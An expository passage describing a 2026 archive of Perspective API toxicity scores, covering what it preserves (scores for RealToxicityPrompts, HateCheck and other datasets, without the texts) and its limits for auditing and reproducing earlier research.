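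Hartmann and colleagues sent 77 datasets to Perspective between 22 May and 28 August 2026 to preserve part of the record. They obtained scores for 5,897,618 of 6,162,826 texts. Most of the failures were in languages Perspective does not support. The archive holds six attribute scores for each text, the time of the query and an identifier, but not the text. Users have to get the texts from the original datasets, and some posts are no longer available. Hartmann and colleagues recommend the archive only as a fixed reference for historical comparison.

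The archive of Perspective scores includes RealToxicityPrompts, so researchers can compare the scores its texts received in 2020 and 2026. It also includes HateCheck and the template sentences from Jigsaw's own bias tests, so an auditor can look up how some identity terms affected the score. But she cannot investigate a puzzling result by changing a word and scoring the sentence again, and a deployer cannot use the archive to score new comments. Someone could train a new model to imitate the archived scores, but it would probably be least reliable on the unusual texts where Perspective's behaviour was hardest to predict. Existing models are also imperfect substitutes. In *Whispering Experts*, the open classifier closest to Perspective agreed with it at a kappa of 0.66, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

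The archive also cannot recover Perspective's earlier versions. A 2019 study relied on a model that Jigsaw has since replaced, and the 2026 scores do not show what that model would have returned. Even the archived scores may come from more than one version, because the work took three months and Perspective never reported which model produced each score.
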